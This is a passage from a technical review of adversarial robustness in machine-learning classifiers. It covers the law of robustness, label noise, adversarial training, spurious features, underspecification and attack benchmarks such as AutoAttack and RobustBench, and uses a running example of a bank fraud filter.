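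The argument depends on label noise. If the true label depended smoothly on a single measurement and no label were wrong, a model with a few parameters could fit any number of examples with a small $L$. The full proof splits each label into a predictable part and a noise part, and shows that training error can fall below σ² only if the model's output correlates with the noise. In effect, the model needs the extra parameters to memorise errors smoothly. Training a small network to imitate a large one doesn't remove this need, because the law applies to the small network almost unchanged.

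Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about $nd$ parameters can be enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so one can put a smooth bump of radius 1 at each training point, with height equal to its recorded label, and add up the bumps. The sum fits every label, including the wrong ones, and its $L$ doesn't grow with $n$ or $d$. But it would be useless as a filter, because a new point nearly always falls outside all the bumps and scores 0. The law gives the size that a smooth fit needs, but a network of that size may not be smooth, and a smooth one may not be accurate on new points.

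### From the theorem to ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks in a discussion they call highly speculative. The main difficulty is choosing $d$, because real pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. The relevant number is a smaller "effective dimension" that nobody knows how to measure reliably.

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on MNIST to resist attack. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Multiplying the 60,000 pictures ($n$) by an effective dimension ($d$) between 15 and 150 gives an $nd$ of about 1 to 10 million. As an estimate of the number of parameters needed, this is somewhat too high, but closer than the 60,000 one would expect from counting labels.

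ImageNet contains about 14 million photographs, each represented by roughly 200,000 numbers. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that the dataset's effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000, which puts the model size required for robustness at 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The networks then being trained to resist attacks on ImageNet had 10⁸ to 10⁹. So perhaps there were no robust ImageNet models because nobody had built one large enough.

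The estimated model size depends almost entirely on the guess about the data's dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published estimate of about 40 dimensions for ImageNet, which with 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached. They had some reason to distrust the lower number, since data packed into a small region can behave as if it had a higher dimension. But the plausible answers are two orders of magnitude apart, so the law can't be used to decide how large an ImageNet model to build.

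The isoperimetry assumption matters just as much. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped it and proved a lower bound for any distribution on a bounded region. This bound is weaker, of order √(n/p), so it no longer rules out a smooth fit with about $n$ parameters. They note that models with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. However, a weaker lower bound isn't evidence that $n$ parameters are enough, and Wu and colleagues describe a large model as necessary but not sufficient.

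They also proved that $L$ is at least of order $n^{1/d}$ for a model of any size. This bound is the reciprocal of Peng and Yang's threshold. For their 300 cars with two predictors, the bound is about 17, so adding parameters would not make a smooth fit to the noise possible. For MNIST it is 1.01, which is too small to rule out a smooth fit.

### Penalising large weights

A larger network lowers the minimum possible $L$, but training may settle on a solution far above the minimum. In Hao and Zhang's linear regression, adversarial risk diverged because fitting the noise made the weight vector $\hat\theta$ ever longer. Its length, $\lVert\hat\theta\rVert$, is the model's Lipschitz constant, and an attacker with budget α can add $\alpha\lVert\hat\theta\rVert$ to the error on an input. The square of a sum of two positive numbers lies between the sum of their squares and twice that sum, so averaging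 over inputs gives

$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + R^{\text{std}} \;\le\; R^{\text{adv}}_\alpha \;\le\; 2\left(\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + R^{\text{std}}\right),$$

where $R^{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary risk. If the ordinary risk is 0.01, the budget 0.1 and the length of the weight vector 20, the adversarial risk is between 4.01 and 8.02, almost all of it from the length. Without label noise, the fitted vector is only a projection of the true one onto the directions that the training inputs span, which is why it then stays short.

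The inequality suggests an obvious remedy. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise the training error plus a penalty proportional to $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, with a factor λ that sets how much the penalty counts. A small λ leaves most of the memorised noise in place, while a large one shrinks the true signal along with it. Hao and Zhang proved that, under some extra conditions, no λ escapes this. For every λ > 0,

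$$\frac{R^{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_\lambda)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2\,R^{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_0)} + \frac{R^{\text{adv}}_\alpha(\hat\theta_\lambda)}{\alpha^2} \to \infty$$

as the number of examples grows, where $\hat\theta_0$ is the fit without a penalty.

They summarise this as showing that the two risks can't both be small, but the formula supports a weaker claim. Its first term compares the ridge model's ordinary risk with that of the unpenalised model, whose risk is itself going to zero. A penalty that raised the ordinary risk from 0.0001 to 0.01 would therefore count as a hundredfold loss, though a bank would probably accept that increase in return for a robust filter. The theorem shows that a model can't be robust and also reduce its ordinary risk at the fastest possible rate, but it doesn't rule out a robust model that improves more slowly.

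The extra conditions require both the variation in the inputs and the size of the true weights to decrease slowly from one direction to the next. If either decreases quickly, keeping only the first few directions gives a model that is both accurate and robust, although in practice it is hard to know how many to keep.

Hao and Zhang present their work as disproving a natural guess prompted by the law of robustness, that a model with many parameters would be robust as well as overfitting benignly. Their result does not contradict the law, which only sets a minimum for $L$. A linear model has one weight for each input dimension, so $p$ equals $d$ and √(nd/p) equals √n. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the law therefore implies that $L$ grows with the amount of data, however many weights the linear model has.

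Their two-layer networks are more telling because they are large enough to fit the noise smoothly, but training doesn't find a smooth fit. The conditions require far more neurons than the square of the input dimension, and more dimensions than examples, so the number of parameters is far above $nd$. The law's minimum is then negligible, yet the adversarial risk still diverges.

### Whether smoother models hold up on new data

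The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out a standard argument that a smaller $L$ should help on new data. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, limits the gap between training error and test error. It shrinks as the largest $L$ in the class shrinks, so a sufficiently small $L$ rules out a large gap. But the argument gives only an upper limit, so the gap can still be small when $L$ is large.

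For classifiers, $L$ can be a poor measure of smoothness, because doubling every score doubles $L$ without changing any verdict. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore used class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different verdict. They proved a version of the law for this measure. Under isoperimetry, a classifier that fits noisy labels with about $n$ parameters must have low stability, and high stability requires about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable, and stability rose along with test accuracy. Measures based on the size of the weights were largely uninformative. Stability is an average, though, so a filter could score well on it and still have a few kinds of fraud close to the boundary, where an attacker would look first.

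The law of robustness concerns training error, and an attacker works on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two "a fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took a step towards solving it. If a model has squared training error $\hat R$ and Lipschitz constant $L$, an attack of size ρ can raise its training error to at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho)^2$. On new data with noisy labels, no model's error can be below σ², with or without an attack. The gap between the two is therefore at least

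$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\right)^2.$$

Suppose the bank's labels flip at random, so that σ² is 0.116, and its filter fits the archive perfectly with $L\rho$ = 0.1. Under attack, the filter's error is at most 0.01 on the archive but at least 0.116 on new messages, so the bank would learn very little by attacking its own training messages. But even the best possible filter would have an error of 0.116 on new messages before any attack, because their recorded labels are noisy too, so the result doesn't show that smooth models are fragile. More and colleagues offer no experiments, so it is unclear how much of the real gap comes from fragility.

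There is some direct evidence that smoothness helps. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, penalised $L$ while training small networks to predict numbers in real datasets. On certain datasets, the networks were both more accurate and more robust to attack. This result fits the weaker reading of Hao and Zhang's theorem, in which a penalty can do more good than harm, but it depends on the dataset and provides little evidence about large classifiers.

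### What adversarial training refuses to learn

Adversarial training replaces each training message with the version that most increases the filter's loss within the budget ρ. It keeps the recorded label and repeats the attack as the filter changes. To fit a mislabelled message, the filter must then give the wrong verdict throughout the ball of radius ρ around it. If a correctly labelled fraud lies within 2ρ of a mislabelled one, their balls overlap, and no filter can fit both at every point.

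Sanyal and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to 15% of MNIST, or about 9,000 of its 60,000 training images. An ordinary network reproduced every label. A network adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which had been given random labels.

This precision is impressive, but the network still learned most of the noise. Roughly 8,100 labels were wrong, after excluding random labels that happened to be right. The network's predictions differed from about one in eight of these and matched the rest. If the same held for messages, the bank could use the filter's training errors as a list of labels to recheck. Nearly every label on the list would be wrong, but the list would miss most of the 3,000.

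On CIFAR-10, the rejected examples were less often mislabelled. With no attack during training, the network's accuracy was 99.98% on the training pictures and 95.25% on the test pictures. With an attack budget of 0.25 (measured as straight-line distance), the figures were 97.23% and 92.77%, and with a budget of 1 they were 86.03% and 81.62%. At the largest budget, the network therefore misclassified about 7,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, most of which were correctly labelled.

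Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the loss in accuracy to rare examples. The training pictures that the adversarially trained network misclassified had higher memorisation scores than average for their class. Several of them had a nearly identical test picture that the network also got wrong, although an ordinary network got both right. They saw the same effect in an artificial problem where the data filled circles of different sizes. Ordinary training classified every circle correctly but drew boundaries very close to many of them. Adversarial training left wide margins around the large circles but misclassified some of the small ones.

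Suppose a dozen frauds in the archive imitate the bank's own letters about pension transfers, and thousands of genuine letters use nearly the same words. Adversarial training would tend to fit the filter as if those twelve "fraud" labels were errors. Small edits to common scams would then be less likely to fool the filter, but it would miss unedited copies of rare scams more easily.

More detailed labels may partly avoid this drawback. CIFAR-100 also groups its 100 classes into broader ones. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on the 100 classes, then merged its predictions into the broad groups. They trained another on the broad groups directly. The first network was harder to fool at every attack budget they tried, without adversarial training. The bank could try something similar by having staff record the type of scam instead of only "fraud".

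### Overfitting to the attacks

In some settings, adversarial training can fit every wrong label without harm. Chen, Cao and Gu proved this for linear classifiers in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (2021), before Wang, Zhang and Arora proved it for two-layer networks. Both results assume similar data, with two clusters and a small share of wrong labels, and in both the error under moderate attacks approaches the noise rate.

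In simulations with 50 training examples and 10% label noise, the distance between the clusters grew with the dimension $d$. When it grew as $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, the error under attack fell steadily towards 10%. When it grew only as $d^{0.2}$, the error fell at first and then rose.

The theorem therefore requires clusters that move apart as the dimension rises, while the attacker's budget stays bounded. Like the later result, it also requires the number of dimensions to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples. For the bank's 100,000 messages, that would be about 10 billion numbers per message. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards understanding neural networks, and it shows that fitting noise under adversarial training isn't harmful in itself.

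On real images, continuing adversarial training for too long usually reduces accuracy under attack, an effect called robust overfitting. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack peaked at 47.35% and fell to 41.42% by the end of training. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 24.79% to 19.75%. Over the same period, the CIFAR-10 network's ordinary accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91%, so someone tracking only ordinary accuracy would have missed the decline.

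Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial training creates label noise of its own. An attack on a picture of a cat may leave it looking slightly like a dog. If one in ten people would now call it a dog, but every such picture keeps the label "cat", the effect on training is like having about 10% of the labels wrong. This sense of label noise is wider than a recorded label that differs from the true one, because it includes cases where an edit makes the true label less certain without changing it.

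They proved a lower bound on this noise that, at least for small attack budgets, grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the original pictures. The experiments support it. Robust overfitting disappeared when they used small budgets or kept only the clearest pictures. They also attacked a set of pictures once, fixed the results, and trained a network on them in the ordinary way, and it overfitted too. The network did not overfit when they added random Gaussian noise to the pictures instead, even with very large changes. Altering the pictures is therefore not enough to cause overfitting, and the direction of the change seems to matter.

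If the labels are at fault, better labels should help. Dong and colleagues trained one network adversarially, softened its predicted probabilities, mixed them with the original labels, and trained a second network on the result. The second network's accuracy under attack peaked at 49.05% on CIFAR-10 and finished at 48.80%, so the drop later in training almost disappeared. But the peak rose by less than two percentage points, so this kind of noise explains the decline during training much better than it explains why accuracy was below 50% to begin with.

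Early stopping takes less computation. It means keeping the network as it was when it did best on held-back examples under attack. Dong and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which several more elaborate forms of regularisation did no better. Theory also gives a reason to stop early. The law of robustness applies only once the training error falls below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping at that level avoids its conclusion, so even a fairly small network might be smooth.

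With early stopping, the bank would have to decide whether accuracy under attack or ordinary accuracy matters more, since the two often peak at different points in training. It would also need correct labels on the held-back messages. If 30% of the frauds among them are labelled "legitimate", as in the rest of the archive, the bank's choice of stopping point would partly favour letting those frauds through.

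## Biased data and features that stop predicting the label

The frauds that staff missed also distort what the filter learns from the ones they caught. If none of the 3,000 missed frauds are parcel notices, then parcel notices make up 86% of the messages labelled "fraud", and three quarters of the other frauds are labelled "legitimate". A filter trained on this archive is likely to let most frauds of other kinds through.

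The word "parcel" is the spurious feature here. A core feature predicts the label wherever the filter is used. A request for the customer's password might be one, if honest senders never ask for it. The learning algorithm cannot determine from the archive which features are core and which are spurious.

Researchers often study this problem with Waterbirds, a set of pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, about 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so the background is a spurious feature, while the bird is the core feature. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

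Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. Its accuracy on test pictures was 97.3% on average, but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. The network had presumably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning to ignore the background.

### Why training favours the easier feature

Training reduces the average loss, and the loss is the same whichever feature produced the right answer. Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns, such as a background, rather than complex ones, such as the shape of an object, even when both predict the label equally well. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this simplicity bias and gives the example of networks that were supposed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on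 metal tokens that differed between hospitals.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use a simple model to quantify this. Each input has a core feature and a spurious feature, whose values each follow a bell curve around one of two centres, one for each label. The core feature's centre always matches the true label, while the spurious feature's centre matches it in a share ζ of the training data.

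A feature's separability, $m$, is the squared distance from either centre to the midpoint between them, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the core feature has $m_1$ = 1 and the spurious one $m_2$ = 4, so their centres lie one and two standard deviations from the midpoint. The classifier adds the two features together, giving the spurious one a relative weight τ. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{2(m_1+\tau^2 m_2)}}\right)\right),$$

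with a plus sign where the two features agree and a minus sign where they conflict. The error function, erf, converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability.

With τ = 0.5, the numerator is 3 where the features agree and −1 where they conflict, which gives accuracies of 98.3% and 24.0%. If the features agree in 95% of the data, overall accuracy is 94.6%. A classifier that ignored the spurious feature would get 84.1% whether or not they agree, so it would score more than ten points lower on an ordinary test.

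The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. The weight that gives the highest accuracy on this training data is about 0.45, and accuracy is still only 28% where the features conflict. If the separabilities were swapped, with $m_1$ = 4 and $m_2$ = 1, the best classifier would get 94% of conflicting inputs right. A spurious feature therefore reduces accuracy mainly when it separates the classes better than the core feature does.

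### The attacker chooses the mixture

If the features agree on a share $p$ of inputs, the classifier with τ = 0.5 has an accuracy of 98.3$p$ + 24.0(1 − $p$)%. On balanced data, where $p$ = 0.5, accuracy is 61%. An ordinary change in the data might lower $p$ somewhat, but a fraudster can reduce it to zero by sending only scams that don't mention parcels, and accuracy on those messages is 24%.

The fraudster needed 69 attempts for an even chance of getting past the earlier filter, which missed 1% of frauds. Here his first attempt has a 76% chance of success. Sagawa and colleagues use a more general form of the same fact, that over all possible mixtures of groups, average loss is highest when every input comes from the worst group. Testers therefore report accuracy for each group as well as on average.

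### Training for the worst group

Strong weight penalties and early stopping, two remedies for memorised label errors, can make this problem worse. When Sagawa and colleagues multiplied the usual penalty on large weights by 10,000, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, and with early stopping it fell to 6.7%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. A network that can't memorise the exceptions can still do well on average by following the background.

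Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Without extra regularisation, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9% but made almost no difference on two other datasets. A network that already fits every training example has almost no loss left to reduce in any group. Group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst Waterbirds group with the strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping.

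Group DRO requires every training example to be assigned to a group, so someone must already suspect the spurious feature. The bank could form its groups from the recorded label and the word "parcel". But the group of messages labeled "legitimate" that don't contain the word would include the 3,000 missed frauds, and training would push the classifier to fit those wrong labels as strongly as the correct ones.

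Group DRO also protects only against new mixtures of the groups in the training data. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers on combinations of breed and background that were absent from training, using computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the hardest version, the training pictures show bulldogs and dachshunds on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis on mountains and in deserts. The test pictures swap the two pairs of backgrounds, as an attacker might. A small network got 47.0% right after ordinary training and 52.8% with group DRO. The best of the six methods tested reached 58.3%, and none passed 70% even with a larger network.

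### How adversarial training can increase the reliance

Adversarial training protects against small edits, but it can make a model rely more on spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analysed this for linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. In their setup, only the core features affect the true answer, but the spurious features are correlated with them.

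The result depends on how one measures the attacker's budget ρ. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all the features, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any one feature. Moayeri and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, the expected squared error under attack is

$$\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2+\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\rho\,\lVert\theta\rVert_*\right)^2.$$

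Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the expected squared error without an attack, and $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ measures the size of the weights. It is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, the length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack.

Without an attack, the best weights on the spurious features are zero. An attack adds a reason to keep $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ small, and spreading the weight over more features can do this. Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of the core one. A weight of 0.5 on each then gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature alone. Splitting the weight reduces the largest weight from 1 to 0.5, which helps against ℓ1 attacks, and shortens the weight vector from 1 to about 0.71, which helps against ℓ2 attacks. The sum of the weights is still 1, so splitting doesn't help against ℓ∞ attacks.

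The sum of the weights can fall if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. If it always equals three times the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it alone gives the same predictions and lowers the sum to ⅓. This matches the results of Moayeri and colleagues, who computed the best weights for artificial data. ℓ1 and ℓ2 training increased the reliance on spurious features, while ℓ∞ training did so only when those features had the larger scale. With very large ℓ1 budgets, the spurious features' share of the total squared weight levelled off at the fraction of features that were spurious, which is 60% for two core and three spurious features.

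They explain this by the attacker's budget. An attacker with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget can concentrate all of it on the core features if the model uses only those, but has to divide it if the model also uses spurious features. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every feature by the full amount at once, so adding features of the same scale gives no protection.

### Backgrounds in real images

To test whether this happens in large networks, Moayeri and colleagues examined 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, covering two network sizes, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and five budgets for each attack type. One test replaced each picture's background with one from the same class or one chosen at random. With random backgrounds, the larger network lost 9.7% of its accuracy after ordinary training and 18.9% after ℓ2 training at the highest budget. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks lost more percentage points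 of accuracy than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did.

They also tested the networks on Waterbirds, retraining only the final layer. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than ordinary training produced.

Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate in general, which complicates these comparisons. The network that lost 18.9% had a standard ImageNet accuracy of 56%, against 76% for its normally trained counterpart. Moayeri and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of difficult picture. On blurred or noisy pictures, where the background still matches the object, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to standard accuracy. It fell by more than that on photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. This supports their explanation, but those photographs also change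 the camera angle, so the background may not account for the whole difference.

### When adversarial training reduces the reliance

In some of Moayeri and colleagues' tests on a wider network, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on spurious features. They note that their theory doesn't explain this. Wang and colleagues later found conditions under which this reduction can happen.

One classifier was trained on clean data. A second was trained on the same data after every input had been moved a small distance ρ against the first classifier. An ℓ∞ attack moves both features by ρ towards the wrong class. When the two features often conflict, the spurious feature's average signal is weaker, so the same step removes a larger share of it.

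Take $m_1$ = 1 and $m_2$ = 4 again, with a standard deviation of 1 for each feature. The core feature's centre is then 1 from the midpoint, and the spurious feature's centre is 2 from it. If the two features agree in 60% of the data, the spurious feature's average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on the true label's side of the midpoint. A step of 0.01 removes 2.5% of that average and 1% of the core feature's average. If they agree in 95% of the data, the spurious feature's average is 1.8, and the same step removes only about 0.6% of it.

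This argument is rough, but working out the best classifier gives a similar answer. For these separabilities and a small ρ, ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the weight on the spurious feature when the features agree in fewer than about 71% of the training examples, and increase it above that. ℓ2 perturbations increase the weight whenever the features agree in more than half of the examples. Wang and colleagues also found that ℓ∞ perturbations can help even when the bias is severe, if the core feature is more separable than the spurious one. Their simulations with repeated attacks during training showed the same patterns.

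The benefit can be very small. In the example with 60% agreement, a budget of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues used for their main comparison, raises accuracy on balanced data by only about 0.01 percentage points. Their experiments also used linear classifiers and artificial data, and they say separability is hard to measure in real data. The bank therefore could not easily predict whether ℓ∞ training would help or harm its filter. It would have to train the filter this way and then test it on frauds without parcels.

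### Non-robust features are not the same as spurious ones

Moayeri and colleagues present their results as evidence against a common explanation of adversarial attacks, that they work because models rely on spurious features. One source they give for it is Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, but the argument there is about features that predict the label well and are easy to alter. Let $g(x)$ be a feature, meaning any number computed from the input and scaled to average zero, and let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. A useful but non-robust feature satisfies

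$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,]>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]<0.$$

The feature usually points to the right label, but an attacker with budget ρ can make it point to the wrong one.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training picture until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, every label would seem wrong. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the new classes at random, and 43.7% when they had always replaced a given class with the same other class, compared with 10% for guessing. The small alterations must therefore contain patterns that also help to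 classify ordinary pictures.

A feature is non-robust if it stops predicting the label when somebody edits it, and spurious if it stops when the data comes from a different source. It can be both. CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same source, so this experiment can't show whether its features would still predict the label in data from another source.

A feature can also be spurious but robust. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures red for five classes and green for the other five, with up to 95% of pictures getting the expected tint. They trained networks on these pictures with ordinary training and tested them on pictures tinted the same way. Networks resisted attack better when the tint was more reliable, and their accuracy rose up to four times as much under attack as it did without an attack. The tint shifted a colour channel by a quarter of its range, which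 a small attack presumably couldn't undo.

This result contradicts the claim that spurious features always make a model easier to attack, but it holds only while those features stay correlated with the label. If a scam mentions a parcel five times, changing two characters won't hide the subject, so the word "parcel" can help the filter withstand small edits. It doesn't help against a fraudster who writes about pensions instead.

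The narrower claim, that many attacks exploit non-robust features, has held up better. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. To estimate how many attacks exploit such features, they also trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If one copy misclassifies an altered picture but the outputs of the others barely change, the attack probably exploits a quirk of that copy.

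By the broadest measure, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network exploited flaws specific to that network when each pixel could change by 3/255 of its range. At 8/255, only 0.2% did, which suggests that larger attacks mostly exploit features that all the copies learned. However, the measure may count memorised label errors as features, since copies trained on the same wrong labels could share the same weak spots.

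It is less clear what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones for learning a general representation of images.

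Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from training data by altering pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these pictures gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks of size 3/255, accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on the original pictures. At 8/255 it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. The network had apparently learned non-robust features again from the altered pictures, so a bank couldn't count on an edited archive to produce a robust filter.

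### Equal test scores, different failures

Suppose the bank trains two filters that behave like the Gaussian classifier with $m_1$ = 1 and $m_2$ = 4. One has τ = 0.35 and the other τ = 0.6. When the features agree in 95% of the data, both filters are right about 94.5% of the time, and you couldn't tell them apart by testing them on 10,000 messages. On messages where the features conflict, the first is right 37% of the time and the second 19%.

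D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on test data similar to the training data. Which model it returns may depend on arbitrary details such as the random starting weights.

They contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the most accurate model for the training data has to use the spurious feature. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained on those photographs relied heavily on the marks. Every well-trained copy of the network would probably have that fault. With underspecification, a model without the fault can score just as well, but training doesn't favor it. The Gaussian example contains some of each, because the best weight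 on the spurious feature is above zero and a wide range of weights around it gives almost the same test score.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary pictures were not reliably the best on pixelated ones. Copies of a larger network, first trained on 300 million other pictures, varied less on pixelated pictures, but their standard deviation was still about eight times that on ordinary ones.

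D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. They also measured how closely each version's associations between gender and occupation matched the real share of women in each job. That correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, so versions with almost the same test score differed widely in how much they relied on gender as a shortcut.

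An attacker who can probe the bank's actual filter benefits from this. D'Amour and colleagues mathematically analysed a simplified neural network and found that a small shift aimed at one model tripled its expected error but barely affected another model that was equally good on ordinary data. If the bank attacks a test copy of its filter and then retrains before deployment, the deployed filter may have weaknesses that the test copy didn't. Retraining would also remove some weaknesses an attacker already knew about, but every version would still learn a preference for parcels from the same archive.

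Later work suggests that wrong labels can make test scores even less informative. Models that do better on data like their training data usually do better on shifted data too. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that this relationship can reverse when the training data contain label noise and many nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label. They observed the reversal in artificial and real datasets and proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers on such shifted data.

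A classifier that scores well on ordinary test data may do badly on new data partly because of the weights it learned to fit wrong labels. In Hao and Zhang's linear models, these weights do little harm to ordinary accuracy until the data shift along directions that varied little in training. If a bank trains ten fraud filters on mislabelled records and deploys the one with the best test score, it could be choosing the one that does worst on new kinds of fraud.

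## Testing for failure under shift and attack

The bank can't choose among its ten filters by their ordinary test scores, so it needs harder tests. It can attack the filters, score them separately on each kind of message, or test them on messages from a new source. All these tests compare the filters' outputs with labels, so the bank also has to know how reliable the labels are.

### Attacks and leaderboards

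An attack-based test searches for a version of each test message, within the budget ρ, that the filter gets wrong. The filter's measured robust accuracy is the share of messages for which the search finds no such version. Because the search can miss versions that the filter gets wrong, this measurement is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, $1 - R_\rho(f)$, apart from sampling error.

How tight the bound is depends on the attack. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one of their own CIFAR-10 networks against several attacks, each allowed to change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The network's accuracy was 61.87% against PGD with 10 steps, 61.11% with 50 steps, and 54.56% against AutoAttack, a stronger test.

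AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if none of them makes the classifier mislabel it. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and maximise different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth changes random square patches and uses only the network's outputs, which helps when a defence has flattened the loss around each picture and left PGD without a useful gradient to follow. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so researchers can't make their own defence look stronger by choosing settings that weaken the attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that AutoAttack gave more reliable results than the original publications for almost all the defences in one large comparison.

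Croce and colleagues built a public leaderboard, RobustBench, around AutoAttack. In April 2026 its leading CIFAR-10 network had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack, again with changes of up to 8/255. An ordinary network on the same list falls from 94.78% to zero, and three published defences keep less than 0.3%. On CIFAR-100, the leading network has 42.66% accuracy under attack. No entry on the CIFAR-10 list is newer than 2024, so the top score may partly reflect where researchers have put their effort since then.

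Attacks designed for a specific defence have often defeated it, and AutoAttack's fixed set of four attacks can't cover every design. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from tailored attacks and ranks each network by its lowest known accuracy under attack. The second-place network would rank first on its AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%, but a tailored attack reduced that to 73.10%. Another network's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Only a proof can give a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and one small network on the list has a proved bound of 32.24% and a measured accuracy of 32.64%.

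Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how much accuracy a network loses on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On unaltered pictures, the adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough because about half of the networks had no published ordinary counterpart, so Bunzel used a related design.

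This loss of accuracy matters to the bank because a fraudster doesn't have to edit anything. The CIFAR-10 leader misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary network Bunzel lists misclassifies 0.5%. If two fraud filters missed frauds at those rates, a fraudster sending one typical scam after another would have an even chance of getting one through within 11 attempts against the robust filter and 139 against the ordinary one.

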